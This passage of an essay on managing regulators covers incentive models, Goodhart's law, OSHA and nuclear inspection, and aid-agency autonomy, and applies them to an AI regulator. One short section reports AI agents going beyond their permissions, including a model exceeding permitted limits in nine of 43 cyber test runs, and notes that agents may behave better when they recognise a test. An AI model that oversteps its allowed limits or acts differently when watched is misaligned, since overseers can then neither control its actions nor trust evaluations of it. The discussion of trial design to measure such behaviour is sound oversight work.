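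It's hard to say how much of the hostility came from the trivial rules. Levin also blamed decades of distrust between unions and management, which OSHA would have inherited even with perfect rules. He faulted inspectors for citing every defect regardless of an employer's safety record. Huber (2007) views this consistency more favourably, arguing that OSHA's leaders used neutral enforcement both to control their staff and to keep political support. Both views have some merit, since treating every employer alike helps an agency rebut charges of favouritism but doesn't protect it from ridicule over trivial rules.

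### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed mathematically how rewarding the measurable part of a job can make the whole job worse. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks. The employer can't see how much effort goes into each, but can tie pay to some imperfect measures. For an inspector, a supervisor's approval or a better chance of promotion would have the same effect as pay.

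Earlier models usually had one task, and the main drawback of a strong reward was that it made the worker's income depend on luck. With several tasks, a reward also changes how the worker divides attention among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume, realistically, that people don't mind working up to a point and will do a fair amount for a fixed wage.

Suppose an inspector works 40 hours a week and has no preference between looking for visible faults and looking for hidden hazards. Each hour on visible faults prevents 1 unit of harm and each hour on hidden hazards prevents 3, but her supervisor can count only citations for visible faults. If nothing depends on the count, she will do whichever task he asks. He asks her to look for hidden hazards, so she prevents 40 × 3 = 120 units of harm. If he then rewards citations, even slightly, she will spend all 40 hours on visible faults and prevent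 only 40 units.

Most inspectors would not switch so completely, because they care about the work. Suppose that this one dislikes neglecting hidden hazards, and dislikes it more with every hour she moves, so that moving the *v*th hour costs her *v*/10 in the same units as the reward. If the reward is *b* for each hour of visible work, she stops where *v*/10 = *b*. She therefore moves 10*b* hours, reaching all 40 when *b* = 4. The harm she prevents is

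10*b* + 3(40 − 10*b*) = 120 − 20*b*

She prevents 100 units with a reward of 1 but only 40 with a reward of 4. With no reward, she prevents more than 100.

That last result depends on her having no idle time. Suppose that on fixed pay she spends 30 hours on hidden hazards and wastes 10, which prevents 90 units. If a small reward leads her to spend only the wasted hours on visible faults, the total rises to 100. If a larger reward leads her to spend all 40 hours on visible faults, it falls to 40.

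The general condition is simple. Let *s* be the share of each extra hour of visible work that comes out of hidden hazards instead of idle time. The extra hour prevents 1 unit of harm and gives up 3*s*, so encouraging it helps only if *s* is below one third. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward, α, contains the same comparison:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, here 1 and 3. The C terms describe how the worker's private cost of effort changes, and C₁₂/C₂₂ corresponds to *s*. The denominator makes the reward smaller when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) or the measure is noisy (σ²). If the numerator is negative, the reward becomes a penalty for citations. An inspector could avoid that penalty by not writing up the violations she found, so in practice it is better to leave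 citations out of her pay.

The case for weak rewards fails if the two tasks help each other. An inspector who goes into a press shop to check the guards may also smell the solvent, so rewarding guard checks leads to more health work too. The case also fails if people do very little on fixed pay. In the example, a strong reward always yields 40 units, so fixed pay is worse if an inspector on fixed pay would spend fewer than about 13 hours on hidden hazards. And managers can reward both tasks if they find a decent measure of the hidden work, perhaps through back-checks, in which a second inspector independently repeats a sample of visits.

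Another option is to divide the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can assign tasks freely should give the easiest tasks to measure to one worker and the hardest to another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. An AI regulator could do this by having different people log incident reports and judge safety claims, and setting targets only for the loggers. However, examiners who never handle incident reports may miss useful information in them.

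The model also supports stricter limits on outside work when an employer can't measure performance well enough to reward it, because the next best option is to limit the activities that compete for employees' effort. On this reasoning, an AI regulator should restrict paid consulting much more for its examiners than for its loggers, even if there were no risk of capture.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control.

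The example of the inspector's 40 hours shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Suppose that nobody rewards citations and that inspectors differ mainly in energy. The energetic ones do more of everything, so those who write more citations also prevent more harm, and a supervisor can learn something from the count. Once the supervisor starts to reward the count, inspectors who work full weeks differ mainly in how many hours they have moved to visible faults. Each hour moved adds citations but reduces the harm prevented by 2 units, so the inspectors with the most citations now prevent the least harm.

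Some people will also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Supervisors can look for cheating, but they will find it much harder to object to an inspector whose citations are all accurate.

### Weighting inspections

OSHA has tried to fix how it counts inspections instead of abandoning the count. If every inspection counts as one, an office can reach its total fastest by visiting small, simple sites. From fiscal year 2016, OSHA weighted inspections in "enforcement units", so that a long investigation of chemical exposure or heat counted for more than a quick visit. This was a sensible use of the logic above, because an inspector gains nothing by avoiding a health inspection that takes three times as long if it also earns three times the units.

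But complicated inspections are not always valuable. OSHA (2019) told its staff that time was one major factor in an inspection's impact, along with the types of hazard, whether employers removed them, and how well the agency had chosen its targets. OSHA's *U.S. Department of Labor Implements New Weighting System* (2019) announced the replacement weighting system, which took effect in fiscal year 2020 and also considers impact and the agency's priorities.

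There seems to be no published estimate of how either system affected injuries or disease. The newer weights are aimed at the right thing, but headquarters still has to judge which inspections will have the most impact. The points also depend more on the kind of inspection than on how well it was done. For example, an inspector who takes air samples while the worst machine is switched off still earns points for a health inspection.

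### Random inspections

Early attempts to find out whether OSHA reduced injuries had little success. Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after a bad year with or without an inspection, so a useless inspection can look effective.

California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems, apparently without intending to help researchers, by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. Each pair was matched by industry and region and, when more than one match was available, by number of employees.

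The researchers also avoided the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA and used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file a claim. Levine (2012), testifying to a House subcommittee, explained that inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few big plants millions of dollars for bad records, the injury rates that very large manufacturers reported more than doubled.

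Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims was 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They detected no loss of jobs, pay or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. By a rough estimate that includes lost wages, each inspection saved about $230,000 over five years.

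Levine slightly overstated the strength of this design when he called it the "gold standard". A Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know the full list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms selected in the draw. Still, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, and no other cause of the later difference is obvious. The study covered only single-site firms in one state, and it could not measure how much the threat of inspection improved safety at firms that were never inspected.

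A later study found much the same effect in a federal programme that had allocated some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that an average inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They then used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. Choosing those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and injuries are far easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

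This kind of targeting is again subject to Goodhart's law, because a firm can stay off the list by reporting fewer injuries. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform found that when OSHA targeted firms by injury rate alone, it inspected many that were fully compliant and missed some whose low rates came from inaccurate reporting. Johnson and colleagues examine in their appendix whether employers' reported rates are valid.

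A more serious limitation is that these studies cover injuries and not occupational disease. Few cases of disease led to a compensation claim when Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote, and a cancer that appears after 20 years would not show up in a five-year follow-up. OSHA now has good evidence about its work on injuries, which was already the easier part of its job to observe. If it sent all its inspectors where the algorithm recommends, it could prevent many more injuries and still neglect the hidden hazards that cause disease, as it did in the 1970s.

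### Which AI incidents could a regulator study this way?

The method needs a lot of incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction in injuries at the usual 5% significance level, a regulator needs roughly 1,850 injuries in the uninspected group, assuming two equal groups and independent events. The federal study implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over five years, so around 70 workplaces in each group would be enough, or more if injuries cluster in the worst ones. Even if inspection halved the risk of disasters, which is a much more generous assumption, the regulator would need about 47 disasters in the uninspected group to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

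There are also far too few frontier developers to divide into two groups. But thousands of banks, hospitals and software firms use AI agents, which can delete the wrong files, leak personal data or go beyond their permissions. A regulator could list these firms, choose some at random, and inspect what their agents are allowed to do and how staff supervise them. It should publish the rules for which firms are listed and keep the full list, so that researchers don't have to reconstruct the comparison group as they did in California.

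Firms' incident logs would be a poor measure of an inspection's effect, because the inspector would probably tell the firm to keep better logs, which could raise the number of recorded incidents even if no more occurred. Insurance claims, fraud refunds and breach reports from affected customers would be more like workers' compensation claims, as long as the inspection didn't change who filed them.

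A regulator could also run trials on the agents themselves. In AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 went outside the permitted limits in nine of 43 runs. If that rate is typical, about 190 runs with a new safeguard and 190 without would usually be enough to show whether the safeguard halves the rate. Such a trial would cost little compared with either OSHA study, but the agent might behave better only because it recognised the test.

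## Civil servants and aid workers: when discretion outperformed monitoring

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows that measuring staff less can sometimes improve their work, but not how often this happens in real agencies. Studies of civil servants in Nigeria and Ghana and of foreign aid workers offer some evidence. Like managers at an AI regulator, managers in these organisations could often count their staff's activity far more easily than they could judge it.

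### Nigeria's public projects

In 2006 and 2007 the Nigerian government traced what a tenth of its federal social spending had bought. Teams of engineers and civil society members, independent of the civil service, visited projects 18 months after their approval. They scored each project from 0 (no hard evidence that anyone had attempted it) to 1 (it matched its full technical specification). Three quarters were small infrastructure jobs, most often boreholes. Work had never begun on 38% of the projects, and only 31% were complete.

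Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared about 4,700 of these scores with how the 63 responsible organisations managed their staff. Interviewers questioned senior managers in each organisation and recorded a consensus answer. Some questions measured autonomy, such as how far staff could shape policy and how flexibly they could work. Others measured incentives and monitoring, which the World Bank's *What makes bureaucracies work better* describes as covering whether an organisation collected performance indicators, how it reviewed them and whether it rewarded staff for achievements.

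Many of these organisations did the same kinds of job. For example, 18 of them built boreholes, so the researchers could compare boreholes with boreholes rather than with small dams, 79% of which had not been started. Organisations that gave staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

*Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) found the same pattern in Ghana. The table shows how the likelihood of starting or completing a project differed when an organisation's management score was one standard deviation higher. That is roughly the gap between an average organisation and one that outscores five in six others.

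| One standard deviation more of | Nigeria: started | Nigeria: completed | Ghana: started | Ghana: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +15% | +16% | +20% | +27% |
| Incentives and monitoring | −16% | −10% | −8% | −12% |

Organisations that scored high on autonomy also tended to score high on monitoring. Each row holds the other score constant, so the second row compares organisations that gave their staff equal freedom but monitored them to different degrees. The figures are therefore not a case against management in general.

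### Which tasks suit discretion?

Ghana's projects look more like a regulator's work than Nigeria's boreholes do. Personnel management and training made up 29% of them, and policy development and advocacy another 23%. No engineers had visited these projects, so the researchers relied on the organisations' own progress reports. They matched 14% of the projects to outside audits, and the audits supported 94% of the completion scores checked.

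Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2020), in *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity*, then asked which management style suited which tasks. They distinguished between whether a task could be defined beforehand and whether its completion could be checked afterwards. Monitoring and incentives did less damage when the task could be defined beforehand, and autonomy helped more when completion could be checked afterwards. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *A balancing act of management approaches*, autonomy's advantage over monitoring was by far the greatest in tasks that were hard to define beforehand but possible to check afterwards.

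In Wilson's terms, those are craft tasks, like an AI regulator's incident investigations. Judging a developer's safety claims is coping work. It has no clear specification, which is a reason not to set targets, but it also has no later check, which weakens the case for autonomy. The Ghana study supports dropping examiners' targets more strongly than it supports expecting examiners to do well without them.

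Research on government purchasing has the same limitation. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, which reports on a study of procurement officers, suggests giving officials more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. An auditor can find out what a ream of paper should have cost, but has no comparable standard for judging the approval of an AI model.

### Aid agencies in unpredictable places

The political scientist Dan Honig studied staff who work even further from their managers. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2019) analysed more than 9,000 aid projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. His book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) draws on a larger database of 14,000 projects. Agency staff, the agencies' evaluation units or outside evaluators had rated each project's success, and Honig put all the ratings on a six-point scale.

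He also gave each agency an autonomy score between 0 and 1, based on surveys of donors and recipient countries. The score combines signs of political security and willingness to give up control, such as how predictable an agency's aid was and whether it tied aid to particular suppliers. It measures field workers' freedom only indirectly, although it correlated fairly well (0.73) with a small survey of aid experts. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) scored 0.80 and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) scored 0.36.

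Honig measured unpredictability with an index of state fragility. All the agencies did worse in fragile countries, but the performance of the autonomous ones fell much less. The model predicts a drop of more than half a point for the least autonomous agency between a country as stable as Armenia and one as fragile as Nigeria, and a drop of about 0.06 of a point for the most autonomous.

Each agency rates its own projects by its own standards, so one agency's 4 may be no better than another's 3. Honig could therefore compare how steeply success fell within each agency, but not which agency did best overall. He found that discretion protects performance when conditions are unpredictable. This is relevant to an AI regulator because a procedure written for last year's models may miss the main risk in this year's.

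Honig also argues for discretion where even the best available measure is only loosely connected to the project's goal. In the mid-2000s both USAID and DFID tried to improve South African municipal government. USAID's contractors held training sessions, usually lasting a day or less, and counted the people who came, a measure one person involved called "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in municipal offices for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on. Some of USAID's implementers could see that the training was failing, but the targets kept them from changing it. Honig judged DFID's project substantially more successful, though far from a triumph.

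A resident adviser also provides much more help than a day in a conference room, so discretion may not fully explain the difference in results.

The Ghana study found autonomy most useful where results are easy to check, while Honig recommends it where they are hard to check. The two can be reconciled because Honig is comparing discretion with a bad target. If the best available target is nearly useless, even mediocre field judgement may be better. Honig calls discretion a second-best strategy, and an AI regulator that relied on its examiners' judgement would do so for the same reason.

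### Why might discretion help?

Honig's main explanation is local knowledge. He imagines an aid project that depends on a government minister. A well-informed field worker senses that the minister is about to lose his job and starts involving career officials who will outlast him. She couldn't prove this to headquarters until it was too late. Economists call such knowledge soft information.

Discretion also gives staff a reason to acquire this knowledge. One USAID interviewee told Honig that very few of her colleagues learned much about the world outside the embassy, because they had no way to use that knowledge. An AI examiner might notice that a developer's engineers become vague whenever she asks about a particular test. If her agency accepts only evidence that fits a form, she will eventually stop noticing such things.

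Freedom may well also attract people who care about the work, but that can't explain much of the Nigerian and Ghanaian results. In both countries the government assigned recruits to organisations from a common pool, and officials rarely moved between them.

Reporting demands may also damage staff's existing motivation, though the evidence for this is thinner. The Blavatnik School of Government's summary says only that autonomy could "possibly" be motivating in itself. Honig's interviewees described pressure to "document more than do" and a fear of taking any action they could not defend, but these complaints are at least as much about caution and lost time as about lost enthusiasm. *Choices, choices*, the International Growth Centre's review of Honig's book, cites evidence that rewards can strengthen motivation instead of crowding it out. For example, paying teachers for attendance improved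 their pupils' learning.

Monitoring could also do harm if officials learned over time how to satisfy a measure without doing the work. Rasul and colleagues think this fits the evidence from both Nigeria and Ghana, where monitoring was more strongly associated with unfinished projects when staff had served longer.

### How far to trust the results

These are mostly correlations. Managers may monitor staff more closely because projects are already going badly, just as OSHA's inspectors often went where there had just been an accident. They may also give more freedom to staff who have proved competent. Rasul and Rogger ran statistical checks that suggested completion rates weren't driving management practices. But they surveyed the Nigerian managers in late 2010, roughly three or more years after the government had approved the projects. If an organisation had tightened its monitoring after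 a bad audit, the survey would have recorded the tighter monitoring, and Rasul and Rogger could have mistaken it for a cause of the poor results.

"Incentives" may also have meant very little in practice. Williams and Yecalo-Tecle (2019), in *Civil service reform and performance management in Ghana and Zambia since 1990*, found that both countries had repeatedly tried to tie individual performance to rewards or sanctions, without a single successful and sustained case. A Ghanaian ministry with a high score for incentives may therefore have had an appraisal system that took up time without changing anyone's pay. That would be evidence against badly run incentives, but not necessarily against well-run ones.

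The Ghana results were also weaker when the researchers used junior staff's descriptions of management instead of senior managers'. This is some evidence against the explanations above, which depend on how much freedom staff believe they have.

Honig's database covers only nine agencies, and much of it consists of agencies rating their own work. He found the same pattern after controlling for who did the rating, which eases that concern, but outside evaluators can also misjudge a project in a place where little can be observed.

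Completion is itself a proxy, because an engineer can confirm that a borehole matches its specification without learning whether the village needed it. The Ghana study gave its top score to any project that reached its target. By that standard, USAID's training sessions in South Africa would have earned the top score for filling the seats. The Ghana study and Honig's case study both found discretion useful, but they used different definitions of success.

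### Staff with better offers elsewhere

The general case for managing by trust depends on how many people deserve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful examiner who uses her own judgement prevents 10 units of harm a year and a careless one prevents 2. If both have to follow a checklist, each prevents 6. With a share *c* of careful examiners, trust is better when

2 + 8*c* > 6, so *c* > 1/2

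If new models make the checklist obsolete, so that it prevents only 3 units, trust is better whenever *c* exceeds 1/8. Honig's finding about unpredictable places follows the same logic, because rules lose value faster than judgement in such places.

A Nigerian official had little prospect of moving even to another ministry. Aid workers can change employers, but no rich industry is trying to hire them away from the projects they oversee. AI examiners can often earn far more at the companies they examine. Suppose an agency recruits 100 examiners a year, 60 of them careful, and that companies hire away 30% of the careful examiners each year while only 10% of the careless ones leave. The agency will eventually have 60/0.3 = 200 careful examiners and 40/0.1 = 400 careless ones, so only a third of its staff will be careful. Halving the rate at which careful examiners leave would give it 400 of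 each.

On these numbers, keeping good examiners matters as much as finding them. The prospect of a company job could also influence those who stay, a form of capture. None of the three studies tested discretion under that kind of temptation.

Strong motivation isn't enough either, because examiners can be devoted to different missions. One may believe that almost any new model could cause a catastrophe, and another that every month of delay leads to deaths that AI-designed medicines would have prevented. Both would work late without being asked, but they might reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. An agency head who relies on trust has to decide what the mission is and make sure that recruits accept it. She also has to tolerate the usual problems with discretion, including inconsistency, prejudice and honest mistakes.

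### Hiring, task assignment, peer review and promotion

A regulator can also recruit people who aren't willing to sacrifice their careers. IGC describes an experiment in Zambia in which job adverts for community health workers stressed either career prospects or helping the community. The career adverts attracted better-qualified applicants who cared just as much about others, and these recruits delivered health services more effectively. An AI regulator could offer a serious technical career, though it should worry more than a health service about where ambitious staff go next.

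Pay can reward ability without rewarding the number of decisions made. IGC also reports an experiment with Indonesian students committed to joining the public sector. Performance pay raised effort only among those with below-average concern for others. When pay depended on a test of ability rather than later effort, the more public-spirited students worked just as hard as they did under performance pay. An AI regulator could set starting salaries with a practical exercise, such as finding planted faults in a model. This would test skill but not integrity, and results from a laboratory task may not hold over several years in a job.

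The Ghana results suggest managing different tasks in different ways, even when the same team does them. Managers can set firm deadlines for acknowledging incident reports. Investigators should choose their own lines of inquiry, with a second team checking the findings. Later checks on safety claims are weak, so colleagues need to review judgements about those claims while the evidence is still fresh.

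In a trial that began in 2014 in King County, which includes Seattle, half the food safety inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks working with a randomly chosen colleague. Each pair took turns leading inspections and scored violations independently. Ho and Elias (2016) report in *Government Under Review* that inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed nearly 60% of the time. The county then used the disagreements to decide which violations inspectors needed more training on.

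AI examiners judging an unfamiliar safety argument could easily disagree more than restaurant inspectors, who have a written code and can see the kitchen. A regulator should pair examiners at random, record each one's view before they discuss the case, and use the results to train examiners instead of ranking them. Agreement would not prove them right, especially if they had all learned the trade at the same two or three companies.

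Promotion is harder because a count of completed reviews is a particularly poor basis for choosing senior examiners if long-serving staff are the best at gaming measures. A panel could instead question candidates about a sample of their past decisions, using the reasons they wrote down at the time, and hear from colleagues who worked with them. Pritchett, a development economist who reviewed Honig's book, contrasts accountability based on accounting with accountability based on an account, meaning an explanation that informed people can challenge. The panel would use the second kind. The panel could still favour fluent talkers or its members' friends, so some members should come from outside the agency.

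Legislators may not accept explanations in place of numbers. Honig traces much of the tight control at USAID to fear of Congress, which had earmarked almost three quarters of the agency's budget. DFID, by contrast, had stable funding and strong support in Parliament. An AI regulator with insecure funding would probably face the same pressure as USAID to produce numbers. IGC points out that an agency cannot easily prove to its funders that discretion works without bringing back the measurement that distorts it. Neither agency's approach protected it for long. Britain merged DFID into its foreign ministry in 2020, and the American government dismantled USAID in 2025.

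## Nuclear inspectors: leading indicators and the Davis-Besse reactor

The studies of OSHA's inspections worked because workplace injuries are common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to prevent reactor cores from overheating and melting, which last happened at an American power plant in 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Between 2000 and 2025, the NRC oversaw around 100 reactors for a total of roughly 2,500 reactor-years, and no core melted. By the rule of three from section 1, this record only rules out an average risk above about 1 in 800 per reactor per year. The NRC has to make decisions about much smaller risks. It spent the autumn of 2001 arguing with one plant's owner over an added risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year.

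The NRC therefore relies on leading indicators, which are measurements that should get worse well before an accident happens.

### Inspectors, risk estimates and colours

At least two resident inspectors work at every large operating plant. They watch tests and repairs, respond when something breaks, and read the owner's reports of problems. Specialists from regional offices visit for particular inspections. The residents can't follow up everything. A plant typically produces several hundred problem reports a month, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

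The NRC uses probabilistic risk assessment to decide what deserves attention. Engineers start with an event that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe. They estimate the chance that each safety system, and each person who should respond, would fail. They multiply these chances to get how often that event should lead to core damage, then add up the results for all events to get a figure for the plant.

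Since 2000 the NRC has combined inspections and measurements in the Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators that owners report every quarter, including unplanned shutdowns, leaks of reactor coolant and failures of safety equipment. Each indicator and inspection finding is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

Suppose a resident inspector watches a test of a backup cooling pump and the pump doesn't start, because mechanics fitted the wrong part a month ago. She first asks whether the owner should have prevented the fault and whether it is more than minor. The owner must correct a minor fault, but it normally stays out of the public inspection report. If the fault is more than minor, she answers a set of screening questions. Most findings are rated green, which means the NRC reports them publicly and leaves the owner to fix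 them.

A dead pump may need a proper risk estimate. Say, with invented numbers, that the plant's risk of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000 a year and would be 8 in 100,000 a year without the pump. The pump was out of action for a twelfth of a year, so the fault added

(8 − 2)/100,000 × 1/12 = 5 in a million

White covers an added risk of between 1 and 10 in a million, so this finding is white. The plant's staff can review and dispute the estimate before the NRC settles on a colour.

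The colour then determines the response, which is set out in a table called the Action Matrix. Its five columns run from "Licensee Response", where the plant gets only routine inspections, to "Unacceptable Performance". One white finding moves the plant into the second column, and inspectors come back to examine the cause. NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* shows that Salem 2, a reactor in New Jersey, moved to that column because of one white indicator from the second quarter of 2016. Further or worse findings lead to larger inspections and involve more senior officials, and eventually the NRC can suspend the licence.

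This avoids much of the trouble OSHA had with its citations. A hundred trivial faults don't add up to a serious one, and an inspector gains little by collecting them. The NRC also generally reserves fines for offences such as misreporting data or punishing workers who raise concerns, which makes sense when owners supply the indicators. The Union of Concerned Scientists, often a critic of the industry, considered the process an improvement. Its *Reactor Oversight Process* points out that the previous scheme rated each reactor only about once every two years and prescribed little action when the ratings were poor.

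### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, which FirstEnergy owned in 2002. The water in its reactor contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks. Sixty-nine tubes passed through the vessel head, a steel lid more than six inches thick, and some had cracked.

In March 2002, workers dealing with the cracked tubes found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, and it had bulged and started to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*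 attributes the discovery to chance.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. Throughout that time the NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, and after colour-coded ratings were introduced, the plant received only green.

The most instructive indicator measured coolant leaks. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute to escape from unidentified places. Davis-Besse had normally lost 0.06 gallons a minute or less. In 1998 the rate rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but the rate then settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, roughly three or four times the old level. This was far below the limit, so the NRC didn't pursue it. FirstEnergy later calculated that the tube beside the cavity had been leaking only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of what the rules allowed.

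An alarm set at twice the plant's own normal leak rate would have gone off in 1999. It might not have led anyone to the reactor's lid, because most of the extra water must have come from somewhere else. Daily readings were also so imprecise that they were sometimes negative. But a limit written in 1973 for every plant was poorly suited to detecting a change at this one.

There were plenty of other signs:

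- Boric acid clogged the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before. Workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. Now they clogged hundreds of times in four years, and they contained rust.
- In 2000, a FirstEnergy official said, he showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

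The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant anyway. He assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor, and he did not know what rust there meant. Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have known, but the reports that reached them covered only matters that somebody had already judged important. Before 2000, inspectors had written about the leaks and the rust. They stopped when a new process limited their reports to issues of more than minor significance.

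### Why the inspection was late

In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several tubes. A crack like that could let a tube shoot out of the lid. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

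NRC staff had good reasons to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks. In September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of five safety principles, and they drafted an order to shut it down. But officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting down the reactor to look. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down just once before, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

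FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February and to take some precautions in the meantime, and the NRC accepted. One official called the precautions "window dressing". The precaution the staff took most seriously was a worker whose only job would be to start the emergency cooling by hand. The NRC later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give this job to somebody who already had other duties.

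The risk estimate was part of the argument. The NRC put the chance that a tube would break loose at 1 in 50 a year and took from FirstEnergy a figure of about 1 in 370 for the chance that such a break would damage the core:

1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1/18,500 a year

GAO reported that this exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted. GAO's consultants also thought that the uncertainty, which nobody had calculated, was large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. A more basic problem is that a risk assessment leaves out possibilities that people have already dismissed. This one covered a tube breaking loose but not acid dissolving the lid. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry considered acid damage in 1993 and decided that somebody would notice a leak before the damage became serious, and the NRC agreed.

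The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The five commissioners rejected this. Meserve (2003) replied for them in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, calling one of the five findings partly correct and the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". GAO found no records to support or refute the claim about money, because the NRC had not documented the meeting at which it made the decision. The NRC sent FirstEnergy a four-page explanation a year later. Outsiders can't judge a discretionary decision fairly if the people who made it didn't record their reasons, and here the lack of records hurt the NRC as much as its critics.

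The NRC's own task force focused on what the inspectors had missed. It made 51 recommendations on inspection, communication and spotting new technical problems, and NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two. The task force also suggested that uneven enforcement of the rule against reactor vessel leaks had encouraged people to think such leaks were harmless. The inspector general separately investigated the missed signs of 2000. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, quotes the phrase "institutional failure" from the discussion that followed.

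GAO also wanted the NRC to look for early signs that an owner's attitude to safety was getting worse. Mainly because of cost, managers at Davis-Besse had spent more than a decade putting off a change that would have made the reactor's lid easier to inspect. The NRC refused to look for such signs, saying that this would amount to managing the plant. The objection was reasonable, since a regulator that helps run a plant will find it hard to judge the results. But the NRC was by then checking FirstEnergy's safety culture before letting the reactor restart, so it evidently thought it could assess safety culture after a near-accident. The two-year shutdown and restart preparations cost the company about $640 million.

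### The industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the companies that owned American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, assess how well each plant runs and give it a confidential rating. INPO can't impose fines. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes its influence to harsh criticism in private and to the involvement of chief executives from every American plant. The executives see one another's ratings at closed meetings, so the head of a badly rated company has to face people whose businesses he is endangering. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement a form of self-regulation and says the companies recognised that one firm's actions affect them all.

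A poor INPO rating can cost a company money even if the public never hears of it, because the insurer NEIL considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL, a mutual, underwrites essentially all property cover for American nuclear plants. Its customers are also its members, so each helps pay for the others' accidents.

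Secrecy makes it easier for engineers to be frank with their visitors, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how good the ratings are. FirstEnergy belonged to INPO while the hole in its reactor was growing. In 1991 GAO found that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations but had not used them in place of its own inspections. Commissioner Bradley Crowell still regards INPO's work as a complement to the NRC's, not a replacement for it (Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

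AI developers have some of the same reasons to police one another, since a disaster at one company could bring severe laws for all of them. But electricity companies mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by sharing what they knew. AI developers competing for the same customers have trade secrets to protect, might gain from a rival's embarrassment, and have no common insurer.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

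Congress and President Trump have pressed the NRC to do more to help nuclear power expand. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the agency to revise its mission so that regulation would be efficient and not limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The mission statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 includes enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed the NRC to cut unnecessary burdens. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order tells the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

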